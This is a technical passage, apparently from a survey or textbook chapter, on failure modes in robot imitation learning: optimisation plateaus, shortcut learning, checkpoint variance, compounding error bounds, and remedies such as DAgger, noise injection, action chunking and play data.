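Even when a network has enough capacity and good enough demonstrations to copy the operator well, training may not find the right parameters. The 2019 list attributed failures at this stage to local optima, but in practice that term covers three separate faults. In the first, the error on the training data stays high although better parameters exist. In the second, the error is low, but only because the policy has learned a rule that works on the recordings and fails on the robot. In the third, successive *checkpoints*, the versions of the parameters saved during training, have almost the same error but very different success rates.

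### Students that disagree with an identical teacher

A high training error doesn't prove that training went wrong, because the network may have no better parameters to find. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) ruled out limited capacity by training students with the same architecture as their teacher, so that the teacher's own parameters were a perfect solution. They measured *agreement*, the share of images for which student and teacher predict the same class.

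With a small network for handwritten digits, the student agreed with its teacher on more than 99% of test images once it had enough examples. With a 56-layer network for photographs in 100 classes, agreement stayed below 80% even with the largest training set. Agreement was also only about 85% with another architecture, a larger collection of photographs, and film reviews. More varied data hardly helped. With five networks together as the teacher, the best of many ways of altering the training images gave 86% agreement, compared with 84.5% for ordinary crops and flips.

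The students did not fully match their teachers even on the images they trained on. A 20-layer student reached 79% agreement there after 300 passes through the data and 83% after 5,000. A different optimiser did worse. Stanton and colleagues then started the student part of the way from random parameters θ_r to the teacher's parameters θ_t:

$$\theta_{\text{start}}=\lambda\,\theta_t+(1-\lambda)\,\theta_r$$

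Training still ended at a poor solution when λ was 0.25 or less, but agreement rose to nearly 100% when λ was 0.375 or more. Starting training from the same random parameters as the teacher made no difference.

A perfect solution therefore existed, but ordinary training did not find it. It is less clear whether the student was in a true local optimum. Agreement still rose by about two points between 1,000 and 5,000 passes, so training may only have been extremely slow. The threshold also matters when an engineer restarts training near a known solution to test whether a network has enough capacity, because if the restart fails, the starting point may have been too far away.

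Later support is indirect because Busbridge and colleagues' results for language models don't separate poor optimisation from limited capacity. Stanton and colleagues studied classifiers, so their results don't show how often training a robot policy settles on the wrong solution.

A student that fails to match its teacher isn't necessarily worse at the task. When the 56-layer student learned from a single teacher, adding synthetic images raised its agreement with the teacher but lowered its accuracy on test images.

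### Low error through a shortcut

Suppose the arm receives 15 commands a second, and the policy's input includes the previous command. In a ten-second demonstration, the operator changes the arm's velocity at only six of the 150 steps. A policy that repeats the previous command is right 96% of the time without using the camera. It is wrong only when the operator starts, stops or turns. In a rollout, the previous command comes from the policy itself, so an arm at rest stays at rest and a moving arm goes straight past the cup.

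This is an example of *causal confusion*, in which a policy relies on an input that accompanies the demonstrator's actions but doesn't cause them. In *Aero-VPA*, Lee (2026) credits de Haan and colleagues with showing that extra inputs can make an imitation policy worse for this reason, and Wen and colleagues with describing the "copycat problem", in which policies repeat their last action. Cowling mentions a similar fault in driving, where a policy may never start moving because a stopped car in the recordings usually stays stopped. Cowling sees the same pattern in the arm that never left its rest pose.

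In causal confusion, unlike the imitation gap, the policy receives the information it needs. The problem also isn't strictly a local optimum. If the shortcut and the correct rule predict the recorded actions almost equally well, the training objective barely distinguishes them, so better optimisation won't help.

### A drone that copied its last command

Lee's experiment shows that a policy can learn a shortcut and still have a low error. The demonstrator was a planning program that knew the position of every tree in a simulated forest. It flew a small drone between waypoints and produced about 5.5 million camera frames. The policy received the camera's colour and depth images, the direction of the next waypoint, the drone's measured velocity and the last velocity command. Its median error was 0.02 m/s on held-out frames from the planner's flights, but the policy failed all 60 of its test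 missions, with 31 crashes and 29 timeouts.

To find out which inputs the policy used, Lee replaced one input at a time with the same input from another frame. The correct commands for the two frames typically differed by 1.13 m/s. Replacing the image changed the policy's command by a median of 0.01 m/s, far less than expected if the policy steered by the image. Replacing the previous command changed it by 0.85 m/s and brought it to within 0.31 m/s of the correct command for the other frame. The policy was repeating its previous command, which in the planner's flights was within about 0.02 m/s of the next one.

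Lee tried several remedies, including withholding the last command and training with DAgger. With DAgger, the planner supplied the labels and took over when the drone was in danger. The table shows the median change in the command (in m/s) after each swap on the planner's frames, and the number of successful missions without the planner's help. A dash means the policy did not receive the input or Lee did not report the swap.

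| Training | Last command | Velocity | Image | Waypoint | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 0.85 | 0.31 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 of 60 |
| The same, last command withheld | – | 1.17 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0 of 60 |
| One round of DAgger | 0.96 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 38 of 180 |
| Two rounds | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 23 of 180 |
| Three rounds, last command withheld | – | 1.10 | – | – | 20 of 180 |
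| Three rounds, last command and velocity withheld | – | – | 0.43 | 0.42 | 24 of 180 |
| Three rounds, both hidden in half the frames | 0.83 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 28 of 180 |
| Three rounds, more weight on changes of command | 0.88 | 0.49 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 28 of 180 |

Without the last command as an input, the policy copied the measured velocity, which is nearly the same number. With both inputs removed, it responded to the image and the waypoint but still had trouble learning the correct rule, and its median error on the planner's frames rose to 0.31 m/s.

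The first round of DAgger produced the first successes, and no later recipe did better. In the states the policies reached themselves, their commands still differed from the planner's by about 0.5 m/s. But the corrections did make the first-round policy respond to the image in some frames from its own states, where swapping the image could change its command by more than 1.4 m/s. Swaps on the planner's frames don't show this response, so a swap test on demonstrations alone can underestimate how much a policy uses an input.

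Besides the shortcut, an imitation gap may have contributed to the plateau, because the planner knew about trees that the camera couldn't see. In 34% of the frames from the first-round policy's flights, the planner's command pointed outside the camera's view or to where the camera had no valid depth reading, compared with 3.7% on the planner's own flights.

The largest improvement came from a safety layer that Lee added outside the policy, which remembers obstacles for 15 seconds and blocks commands that lead towards them. With this layer, the first-round policy succeeded in 94 of 180 missions instead of 38, although more missions ran out of time. All these results come from simulation, with one training run per recipe, so small differences between the recipes may be due to chance.

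### Shortcuts in vision-language-action models

Large pretrained models learn shortcuts too. In *Perturbot*, Liu, Sima and colleagues (2026) trained the vision-language-action model π0.5 on a real robot to put named objects into named containers. In 50 trials they made the gripper close on nothing. The robot lifted the gripper anyway in 82% of them, almost as often as when it had grasped an object (94%).

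Doubling the number of demonstrations raised success on the ordinary task from 42% to 48%, but the robot still lifted an empty gripper in 80% of trials. In successful demonstrations, the robot always lifts after closing the gripper, so more demonstrations can't teach the policy to check whether it is holding anything. Liu and colleagues therefore added recordings of random movements and failed attempts, labelled with what the robot actually did. This alone reduced empty lifts to 44%. When they also inserted distracting objects into the wrist camera's images and made the instructions more detailed, empty lifts fell to 24% and task success rose to 84%.

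Removing an input was again a poor remedy. Without the wrist camera, the robot reached for a distracting object in 12% of trials instead of 68%, but its task success rate fell from 42% to 26%. Liu and colleagues therefore score policies on two kinds of edited input. Some edits, such as placing a distractor away from the gripper's path, should leave the action unchanged, while others, such as naming a different object, should change it in a known way. A policy that ignores the camera does well on the first kind and badly on the second. Across 36 checkpoints, the combined score had a rank correlation of 0.72 with how well the policy avoided shortcut failures on the robot. For ordinary task success, the correlation was 0.31.

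A network can also learn both a shortcut and the correct rule. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) moved objects from their training positions. Five of the six models they tested closed the gripper almost exclusively at the old position. The sixth, π0.5, reached the moved object in 29 of 200 attempts by a strict count. The researchers then blocked two routes by which the instruction influences the action, one at a time. Correct reaches fell to 0 when they blocked the route through the image, where the model locates the named object, and rose to 64 when they blocked the direct route from instruction to action.

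The model could therefore find the object by sight, but an association between the instruction and the old location usually overrode this. In the original scenes, the robot reached the object in 199 of 200 attempts even with the direct route blocked. Both routes lead to the same place in those scenes, so an ordinary test can't detect the conflict. Zhang and colleagues used this finding to strengthen one route and suppress the other while the model runs. This raised success on a benchmark with moved objects from 16.6% to 40.8% without retraining.

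Some shortcuts make a model perform far below chance. In *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), GR00T-N1.6 had to take one of two objects. It chose correctly in every trial when the instruction named a position. When the instruction named a colour and the objects had swapped places, it chose correctly in only 5% of trials, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The model had apparently learned to move down at the word "red", because the red object had always been the lower one. In another task, models learned to pack a burger and then the fries, and treated a single remaining burger as the signal to start on the fries. When a run began with only one burger, they skipped it.

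Changing the order of training is another possible remedy. In *Breaking the Vision–Action Shortcut*, Lin, Shailesh and colleagues (2026) first train the part of the model that produces actions without any images, giving it the gripper's target position instead. They then add images through a narrow channel that must carry enough information to reconstruct that position. Across four models, this raised success on a benchmark with altered scenes by 3.9 to 10.7 percentage points. The gain is useful but modest, and the method still depends on demonstrations in which the image and the correct position vary enough to be learned together.

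### Success that changes between checkpoints

Even a policy that uses the right inputs can be good at one point in training and poor shortly afterwards. Kripner and Straka (2026), in *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data*, trained π0.5 to move a chess king between named squares and tested each checkpoint in 1,000 simulated trials. In a run with 10,000 demonstrations, one checkpoint succeeded in 29% of trials and a later one in 49%. With so many trials, luck can't explain the 20-point gap. Success went up and down during the run, even though the error of the predicted actions fell steadily.

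The likely cause is the random choice of batches in gradient descent, which keeps the parameters jittering even when training has otherwise finished. The jitter hardly affects single predictions, but a rollout applies the slightly altered policy hundreds of times, which amplifies the effect. *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise* (2023) studies this amplification in simulated robots, text generation and simple linear systems.

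An invented linear example shows the size of the effect. Let x_t be the gripper's distance from the operator's path at step *t*. Without correction it grows by 5% a step, and the policy corrects a fraction *k* of it:

$$x_{t+1}=(1.05-k)\,x_t$$

Suppose the gripper starts 1 mm off the path. If *k* is 0.06, the distance shrinks by 1% a step and is 0.13 mm after 200 steps. If *k* is 0.04, it grows by 1% a step and reaches 7.3 mm, which is enough to miss a cup's handle. At a distance of 1 mm, the two policies' corrections differ by only 0.02 mm, which would barely change the held-out error. A small difference in distance can also decide the outcome, because the gripper either catches the handle or misses it.

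### Averaging the parameters

The usual remedy is to average the parameters over many updates, so that the jitter partly cancels out. *Stochastic weight averaging* (SWA) takes the plain average of several checkpoints. An *exponential moving average* (EMA) is updated throughout training and gives recent parameters more weight:

$$\bar\theta_t=\beta\,\bar\theta_{t-1}+(1-\beta)\,\theta_t$$

With β at 0.999, it covers roughly the last thousand updates.

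In the example, suppose that *k* follows a bell curve across checkpoints, with a mean of 0.06 and a standard deviation of 0.02. The gripper drifts away whenever *k* is below 0.05, which happens at about 31% of checkpoints. The average of 16 independent checkpoints has a standard deviation of 0.005, so it falls below 0.05 about 2% of the time. Real checkpoints from one run resemble each other, so averaging them removes less of the jitter than this. Averaging also works only if the checkpoints lie close together around a good solution. The average is still poor if the checkpoints surround a poor solution, like those that Stanton and colleagues' students reached, or if the policies all use the same shortcut.

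Reducing the learning rate (the size of the updates) to zero at the end of training, called a *cool-down*, also removes jitter. When Kripner and Straka continued training from the 29% checkpoint with a cool-down, success rose to 60%. The same number of updates without a cool-down raised it to 49%, so the cool-down itself accounts for about 11 points. In what Kripner and Straka call initial results, SWA over the same updates reached 57%, which is too close to 60% to tell the two methods apart. This makes sense if both mainly remove the same noise. *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise* likewise finds that EMA adds nothing in convex problems, which have no poor local optima, if the learning rate is already optimal.

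*SeWA* (2025) compared several averaging methods in behaviour cloning, including SWA and EMA, and all of them did better than training without averaging. Evidence from real robots is thinner. In Cowling's study, two Diffusion Policy models trained with EMA started moving in 12 of 20 rollouts, compared with 2 of 20 for their counterparts without it. But the counterparts were trained in separate runs, so something other than averaging may explain the difference. EMA made no difference for π0.5, or for Diffusion Policy when the demonstrations left out the idle moments before the first movement.

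An engineer could instead test every checkpoint on the robot and keep the best one. In robomimic, an earlier study that Cowling cites, choosing by lowest validation loss instead could give a policy that did 50 to 100% worse than the best one. But a checkpoint can score best in a few rollouts by luck. If ten checkpoints all have a true success rate of 50% and each gets 20 rollouts, the highest measured success rate will be about 67% on average. The engineer therefore has to test the chosen checkpoint again in new rollouts before comparing it with another policy.

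## States the demonstrator never visited

Averaging the parameters can make a policy's errors smaller, but every learned policy still makes some. In a rollout, an error at one step can make the next error larger. This can't happen on held-out demonstrations, because the next observation comes from the recording regardless of what the policy does.

Suppose the policy moves the gripper 3 mm too far to the left on its way to the cup. The camera then shows the cup slightly further to the right than in any demonstration. The policy wasn't trained on such images, so its next action is likely to be worse, perhaps 5 mm off, and the next image will be even less familiar. Xu, Li and Yu (2020), in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, explain compounding error in the same way. A rollout may also expose a shortcut, as Lee's drone flights did, but errors can compound even if the policy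 uses the right inputs.

### One unrecoverable mistake

In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose the task has H steps and the policy chooses from a finite list of actions. In the demonstrator's states, the policy picks a different action from hers with probability ε. After its first mistake, it never recovers, and it loses that step and every later one.

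Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give the calculation for this case. The first mistake comes at step *t* with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) and loses H − t + 1 steps, so the expected loss is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H}\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}(H-t+1)=H-\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\big(1-(1-\varepsilon)^H\big)}{\varepsilon}\approx\frac{\varepsilon H^2}{2}$$

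The approximation holds when εH is small. With an error rate of 0.001 per step over 100 steps, the exact expected loss is 4.89 steps and the approximation gives 5. The policy makes a mistake in 9.5% of runs, and those runs lose about 51 steps on average. Doubling the task to 200 steps raises the expected loss to 18.8 steps, nearly four times as much, although the policy matches the same 99.9% of the demonstrator's actions on held-out recordings.

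The loss grows more slowly if mistakes can be corrected. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, consider how much loss a single mistake would add if the demonstrator took over immediately afterwards. If it would never add more than *u* steps, the expected loss is at most uεH. With *u* at 3 and the same ε, this bound is 0.3 steps in a task of 100 steps and 0.6 in a task of 200.

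In this bound, however, ε is the policy's error rate in the states it reaches itself, which held-out demonstrations don't measure. An operator who nudges the cup can easily adjust her grasp, but a policy that has never seen her do so may not be able to. The loss therefore grows linearly only if the mistakes are correctable and the policy has learned to correct them.

### What more demonstrations and more questions can gain

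Both calculations take the error rate as given. Rajaraman and colleagues instead asked how the loss depends on the number of demonstrations, N. They assumed a finite number of states, |S|, and let the demonstrator follow a different rule at every step. If the demonstrator always takes the same action in a given state at a given step, the expected loss of behaviour cloning is at most a constant times |S|H²/N. Doubling the task length, H, may therefore require four times as many demonstrations for the same loss.

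They also proved that no method can improve on this rate in the worst case, even if the learner runs its own policy for N episodes and asks the demonstrator what to do in every state it reaches. In the tasks they constructed, the learner may later reach a state it didn't see in those episodes. It then doesn't know what the demonstrator would do there or where each action leads, and a wrong guess increases its loss for the rest of the run. A learner that knows the effects of its actions, for example from an accurate simulator, can do better. Its loss grows at most with H^1.5, so doubling the length requires about 2.8 times as many demonstrations to guarantee the same loss.

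In some settings, the task's length doesn't matter at all. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analysed behaviour cloning with log loss, the penalty −ln π(a|s). Let R be the highest total reward possible in one run, *n* the number of demonstrations and |Π| the number of policies that the model can represent. For a deterministic demonstrator, the expected loss is at most a constant times

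$$\frac{R\,\ln|\Pi|}{n}$$

H does not appear in this bound, so a longer task doesn't need more demonstrations if the robot earns a single point for delivering the cup. If it can earn a point at every step, R equals H and the loss grows linearly with H.

The length drops out because log loss adds up the penalties over a whole demonstration. Training therefore limits the chance that the policy departs from the demonstrator anywhere in a run, not just at a single step. If it departs in 2% of runs, it loses at most 2% of the total reward, however long the runs are.

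The result holds only if the model can represent the demonstrator's policy and uses the same parameters at every step. If it has to learn a separate rule for each step, the factor H returns. Quadratic growth can also return when the demonstrator varies her actions and every step earns a reward, unless her mistakes are correctable in roughly the sense above. Foster and colleagues show that, without further assumptions about the model, asking the demonstrator questions cannot in general improve on log-loss cloning.

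Foster and colleagues tested the prediction in a simulated walking task and an Atari game, scaling total reward to the same range for every episode length. The clones' losses did not grow with length, and in the Atari game they fell slightly. Even so, the researchers think cloning is probably less stable in practice and asking the demonstrator questions probably helps. They suggest the usual theoretical assumptions are too coarse to explain why.

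### Small errors in continuous actions

A robot's commands are usually continuous, so a policy almost never outputs exactly the operator's velocity. Because it departs from her in every run, a limit on the chance of departure is no use. The outcome depends on whether small departures shrink or grow.

In an invented example, let x_t be the gripper's sideways distance from the operator's path, and u_t the policy's correction:

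$$x_{t+1}=0.5\,x_t+u_t$$

Without any correction, the distance *x* halves at every step, as it might if a low-level controller kept pulling the arm back to its planned path. The operator's correction is −0.3*x*, so only a fifth of the distance remains after each step. If the policy has instead learned a correction of +0.6*x*, the distance is multiplied by 1.1 at every step, and an error of 1 mm grows to 2.6 mm after ten steps, 11 mm after 25 and about 117 mm after 50. In demonstrations where the operator stays exactly on her path, *x* is always zero and so are both corrections, so the policy's training and held-out errors would be zero.

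A policy that made no corrections would be safe in this example. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) that some harder tasks have no such easy solution. In these tasks, the expert's policy is smooth and deterministic, and the effect of a disturbance dies away exponentially both when the expert controls the robot and when the robot receives no commands. But if the learned policy is also smooth and chooses one action at a time from the current state, its error in rollouts can exceed its error on demonstrations by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task. Adding random noise to its actions doesn't prevent this if the noise has the same distribution in every state.

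The proof uses two robots that respond differently to commands, each with its own expert. Each expert's policy would make the other expert's robot unstable, and the learner has too few demonstrations to tell which robot it controls. It could keep both robots stable by doing nothing, but then it would not match the demonstrations. If it tries to match them, it makes at least one robot unstable.

Simchowitz and colleagues also found that behaviour cloning can avoid the problem if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the expert's usual path. A policy may also avoid it by committing to a chunk of several actions at a time, or by using randomness that depends on the state, as diffusion policies do. In a simulation of one hard task, a diffusion policy did better than ordinary cloning, and executing actions in chunks improved it further. Sending random commands, or none, caused larger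 errors at first, but these errors didn't accumulate, and both approaches eventually did better than every learned policy.

If the robot can be unstable without control, as a walking robot usually is, then any method that learns only from the expert's recordings will have errors that grow exponentially in the worst case, so the engineer needs different data.

### Why the results do not contradict each other

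The theorems hold different things fixed as the task gets longer.

| Result | Held fixed | Worst-case growth | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ross and Bagnell | Error rate in the demonstrator's states | Quadratic | Unrecoverable mistakes |
| Ross and colleagues | Error rate in the policy's own states | Linear | Correctable mistakes |
| Rajaraman and colleagues | Number of demonstrations | Quadratic | A separate rule for each step |
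| Foster and colleagues | Number of demonstrations | Linear, or none if total reward is capped | Deterministic demonstrator, parameters shared between steps |
| Simchowitz and colleagues | Error in the demonstrator's states | Exponential | Continuous actions, smooth policy, one action at a time |

If ε is fixed at 0.001, a 200-step run has twice as many opportunities for a first mistake as a 100-step run. If the number of demonstrations is fixed instead, each demonstration of the longer task contains more steps to learn from, which can offset the extra opportunities. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that behaviour cloning would need only one demonstration to solve Ross and Bagnell's worst-case task perfectly. The task therefore shows how much damage a given error rate can do, but it doesn't show how many demonstrations are needed to reach a low error rate.

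The exponential result concerns the ratio of the policy's total loss to its error on the demonstrations. The total loss can't exceed the value of the whole task, but a tiny error on the demonstrations may be enough to cause a large loss. This problem doesn't arise in the results for discrete actions, because there a policy can choose exactly the demonstrator's action.

Errors don't grow exponentially in every continuous task, either. Foster and colleagues' walking task had continuous actions, and the loss didn't grow with the task's length. The theorems show what can happen under their assumptions, but an engineer still has to run the policy to find out how errors grow on a particular robot.

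### Asking the demonstrator about the policy's states

Ross and colleagues introduced the most direct remedy, DAgger. The engineer first trains a policy on ordinary demonstrations. In each later round, the engineer runs the latest policy, asks the demonstrator what they would do in the states it reached, and trains a new policy on all the data collected so far. After the last round, the engineer keeps the policy that does best in validation.

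Ross and colleagues prove that, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to the task's length, at least one of these policies does nearly as well in the states it reaches as the best single policy does on all the states collected. If mistakes are correctable, the loss then grows linearly with the task's length. The proof assumes a strongly convex penalty, which has no poor local optima, but the penalty isn't convex when training a neural network. The guarantee is also weak if no policy the network can represent fits all the collected states well.

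In the DAgger paper's first experiment, a linear policy trained on labels from a human steered a kart around a track floating in space. Ordinary cloning did not improve with more laps, because the human's laps were all similar and contained few recoveries. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off after five rounds and never after 15. Each round was one lap with about 1,000 labels at five per second, so 15 rounds took about 50 minutes of driving.

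In Super Mario Bros., the demonstrator was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The clone sometimes ended up right against an obstacle and stayed there, because no demonstration showed how to get away. DAgger collected the planner's labels in those positions. Its policies travelled about 3,000 of roughly 4,250 units per level and did better than the clone and two earlier methods. An imitation gap may have limited them, because the planner could see internal game state that they could not.

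DAgger's main drawbacks are that it takes up the demonstrator's time and risks running a poor policy. After the first round, the demonstrator has to say what she would do in each situation while the policy controls the robot, so she doesn't see the effect of her answers. A poor policy can also break things or keep the robot in useless states. Letting the demonstrator take control for part of each early round slightly improved the Mario results (3,030 units against 2,980), but leaving her in control for too many rounds slowed learning.

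More rounds don't always help, as Lee's drone experiment showed. If the model is too small, methods like DAgger can keep the worse of two policies.

In *Generative adversarial imitation learning*, the classifier-based training that Takebayashi and colleagues adapted for their four-legged robot, the policy learns from its own rollouts instead of from the demonstrator's answers. Xu and colleagues prove that, if this training succeeds, the loss grows at most linearly with the effective length of the task, whereas behaviour cloning's loss grows quadratically in the worst case. They don't claim that the method is better overall. It needs many rollouts, which are hard to collect on a real robot.

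### Adding noise while the demonstrator works

An engineer can also collect unfamiliar states without running the learned policy. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) add random noise to the operator's commands before the robot executes them, but record the commands without the noise. In the gripper example, the noise might push the gripper 1 mm off the path. The operator then commands a correction of −0.3 mm, so a policy that would command +0.6 mm has an error of 0.9 mm on that recording. Training on the recording can correct this error, which would not have shown up in the original demonstrations.

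The training data should record the command the demonstrator intended, rather than the command with noise added. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, training on the noisy commands gave very poor results when the noise was strong, while training on the intended ones improved performance. Some demonstrations should also be recorded without noise. In a nonlinear system, random disturbances don't simply cancel out, so the noisy runs can drift away from the expert's normal path. A policy trained only on those runs then has too little data about that path.

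Zhang and colleagues prove that if noise is added during half the demonstrations, rollout error is at most proportional to the task's length times the error on the recordings with and without noise, instead of growing exponentially. The proof requires that the expert can recover from disturbances and that both the policies and the robot's response are smooth. The noise can be fairly large within the limits set by this smoothness, and larger noise within those limits improved the results in HalfCheetah.

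Adding noise to the demonstrator's actions during data collection worked about as well as DAgger in HalfCheetah, although it collected all its data in one round and never ran the learned policy. In a simulated humanoid, DAgger could do worse because its early policies performed badly and reached states that were poor for training. Noise is therefore attractive when the demonstrator is available only once. Undirected robot play also reaches unfamiliar states, but the data may not show how the demonstrator would recover from them.

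The evidence comes from simulations in which trained policies acted as the experts. These policies respond to every disturbance immediately, whereas a human operator needs time to react. Gripping a cup also isn't smooth, because contact changes the forces abruptly. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that equal noise in every direction may not suit highly dexterous robots, and such noise would make it very hard for an operator to thread a needle.

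### Committing to several actions

*Action chunking*, in which the policy executes several actions before it observes again, requires no new data. In the gripper example, suppose the policy predicts a wrong first correction of +0.6x, followed by three zeros because it predicts that the first correction will have worked. A 1 mm error grows to 1.1 mm at the first step, then halves at each of the next three, to 0.14 mm. If the policy observed and corrected at every step, the error would grow to 1.46 mm after four steps.

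Zhang and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If the robot is stable without the policy's corrections, and the policy's actions would be stable in its internal model of the robot, then long enough chunks keep the rollout error within a constant multiple of the error on demonstrations. The constant does not depend on the length of the task, and the model doesn't need to be accurate. The required chunk length grows only logarithmically with quantities that describe the system's stability.

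A test of this used a difficult simulated task, hanging up a tool, with policies trained on 100 demonstrations from a deterministic expert. Success rose sharply when the robot executed slightly longer chunks of actions. Predicting more actions without executing more of them made much less difference, so better predictions can't be the main explanation. The policy commanded the gripper's position while a fast low-level controller moved the joints, which gave the robot the necessary stability.

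HalfCheetah has no such controller, and chunking made its performance much worse. If the gripper's distance from the path grew by 20% with each uncorrected step, executing four actions without a new observation would roughly double it. Longer chunks also delay the robot's response to outside events. At 15 actions a second, a chunk of eight lasts about half a second, and a cup on a belt moving at ten centimetres a second travels about five centimetres in that time.

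### Giving some recordings more weight

Sometimes the recordings contain the necessary states, but in the wrong proportions. For example, a sensor may record more often in one room than another, or the engineer may keep only short segments of each demonstration. Training then fits the policy mostly to states that are common in the data, even if they will be rare in use.

Seo, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Behavioral Cloning via Robust Stationary Distribution Correction*, address this with a method called DrilDICE. Let C_π(s) be the policy's error in state *s*, d_D the recorded distribution of states and actions, and *d* another possible distribution. The objective is

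$$\min_\pi\max_d\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d}[C_\pi(s)]-\alpha\,D_f(d\,\|\,d_D)$$

The maximisation selects a distribution in which the policy does badly, but the second term penalises distributions far from the recordings. A constraint also allows only distributions that some policy could produce, given how states follow one another. Without this constraint, the method could put nearly all the weight on a few difficult states that no policy would visit so often. Once the maximisation has found a distribution, training gives more weight to recordings from it.

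In a small grid of four rooms, Seo and colleagues raised one room's share of the data from 8.9% to 40%. On a scale where the expert scores 100 and random behaviour 0, ordinary cloning scored 88.5 and their method, DrilDICE, scored 95.0. In the worst quarter of runs, cloning scored 55 and DrilDICE 80. The gap was much larger in one simulated walking task with unbalanced data, where cloning scored 22.9 and DrilDICE 73.7. In one setting of a hopping task, cloning scored 27.7 and DrilDICE 25.6, a difference well within random variation.

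Reweighting needs neither a demonstrator nor new rollouts, but the policy can't learn from it how to recover from a mistake if no recording contains a recovery. Seo and colleagues also exclude changes in how the environment responds to actions.

### When the world has changed

Unfamiliar states can also come from a change in the environment, such as a table becoming slippery. To distinguish this from compounding error, the engineer can have the operator teleoperate the task in the new setting, then measure the policy's error on those recordings. If the error is high, the policy performs poorly in the new setting even in states the operator would reach. If the error is low there but high in the policy's own rollouts, the policy's actions are probably leading it into unfamiliar states. Both can happen together, since an unexpected slip may start the compounding.

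The distinction affects the choice of remedy. If engineers add noise or collect labels only on a dry table, the policy learns to recover only on a dry table. DAgger can help with a changed world if the policy runs in the new setting and the operator labels the states it reaches there. Training in more varied environments makes a new setting less likely to be unfamiliar, but engineers can't anticipate every change.

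For the remaining cases, *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) proposes a policy that can stop. The learner has ordinary demonstrations from the training environment, plus recordings from the new environment that show the same expert's states but not her actions. Dashcam videos from another city, for example, show the road but not the steering commands.

For a deterministic expert, SeqRejectron starts with all the policies that match the training demonstrations exactly. It runs one of them and uses a small group of the others as *validators*. The robot stops as soon as any validator would choose a different action. The method selects validators using the state recordings from the new environment, so that they usually differ from the running policy no later than any other candidate would. The expert's own policy is among the candidates, so the robot usually stops before it does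 something she wouldn't.

A few validators are enough, however long the task is. If 20 validators and one further candidate are drawn at random from the same distribution, then by symmetry the chance that the candidate disagrees before all the others is at most 1 in 21, or just under 5%. Goel and colleagues use this argument to show that a suitable way of choosing validators always exists. When the expert varies her actions, stopping at the first disagreement would be too strict, so the method adds up the differences between the policies' action probabilities and stops when the total exceeds a limit.

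If the total cost of a run is capped and there are about *n* recordings from each environment, the robot's stopping rate in the training environment shrinks roughly as √(ln|Π|/n). The amount by which it does worse than the expert in the new environment before stopping shrinks at the same rate, so halving both takes about four times as many recordings. Goel and colleagues also extend the guarantees to models that can't represent the expert exactly, and these guarantees weaken gradually as the mismatch grows.

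However, the guarantee limits unnecessary stops only in the training environment. In the new one, the robot may stop at the first step of every run and still satisfy the guarantee. The calculation also ignores whatever happens after the robot stops. That may be reasonable for an arm that can hold still above a table, but not for a car in traffic. Goel and colleagues give the example of a car trained on dry roads that pulls over in a blizzard, but pulling over on ice is a manoeuvre the car never learned. A policy that stops therefore needs a safe way to stop, which the engineer has to design and test separately in the new conditions.

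## Learning from play data

A policy is less likely to meet unfamiliar states if its training data cover a wide range of states. One way to get varied data is to collect *play data*, which are recordings of undirected interaction with objects. In human play, an operator controls the robot and does whatever interests her. In robot play, the robot acts without an operator. Human play usually contains the skills the engineer wants, but they are unlabelled and mixed with everything else the operator did. Robot play may not contain those skills.

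### Turning play into demonstrations

In *Learning Latent Plans from Play*, Lynch, Khansari and colleagues (2019) recorded up to seven hours of human play at a simulated desk with a block, a drawer, a sliding door and three buttons. The operators did not reset the scene or label what they were doing.

*Hindsight relabelling* turns such a recording into training data. A program cuts out a short window and treats its last state as the goal. The goal must be reachable, because the operator's actions in that window did reach it. The policy receives the current state s_t and the goal s_g, and training minimises the average penalty over the κ steps of the window:

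$$-\frac{1}{\kappa}\sum_{t}\ln\pi(a_t\mid s_t,s_g)$$

This is behaviour cloning with the goal as an additional input. If the operator slides a cup to the left and then knocks it over, one window becomes a demonstration of sliding and another of toppling. At 30 steps a second, seven hours of play contain 756,000 steps, and a window can start at nearly every one.

Lynch and colleagues compared how varied each kind of data was by dividing the possible positions of the block, door, drawer and buttons into bins and counting the combinations that occurred. For the same recording time, human play covered 4.2 times as many combinations as demonstrations of 18 tasks, and 14.4 times as many as random commands. A person who sees a button tends to press it, whereas random commands seldom touch one.

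### Many routes to the same goal

An operator can move the cup by lifting or pushing it, and can go around a box on either side. The windows then contain different actions for the same current state and goal, and a simple policy may average them. This problem is worse in play data than in ordinary demonstrations because nobody asked the operator to use one method.

Lynch and colleagues' method, Play-LMP, is a latent-variable policy whose code *z*, called a latent plan, represents the route. It trains three networks together:

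- The *plan recogniser* receives the whole window and outputs a bell curve of codes, q(z|τ), where τ is the window.
- The *plan proposer* receives only the first and last states and outputs its own bell curve, p(z|s_c, s_g), where s_c is the first state.
- The *action decoder* is the policy. It receives the current state, the goal and a code sampled from the recogniser, and predicts the operator's actions.

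The training objective is

$$-\frac{1}{\kappa}\sum_t\ln\pi(a_t\mid s_t,s_g,z)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid\tau)\,\|\,p(z\mid s_c,s_g)\big)$$

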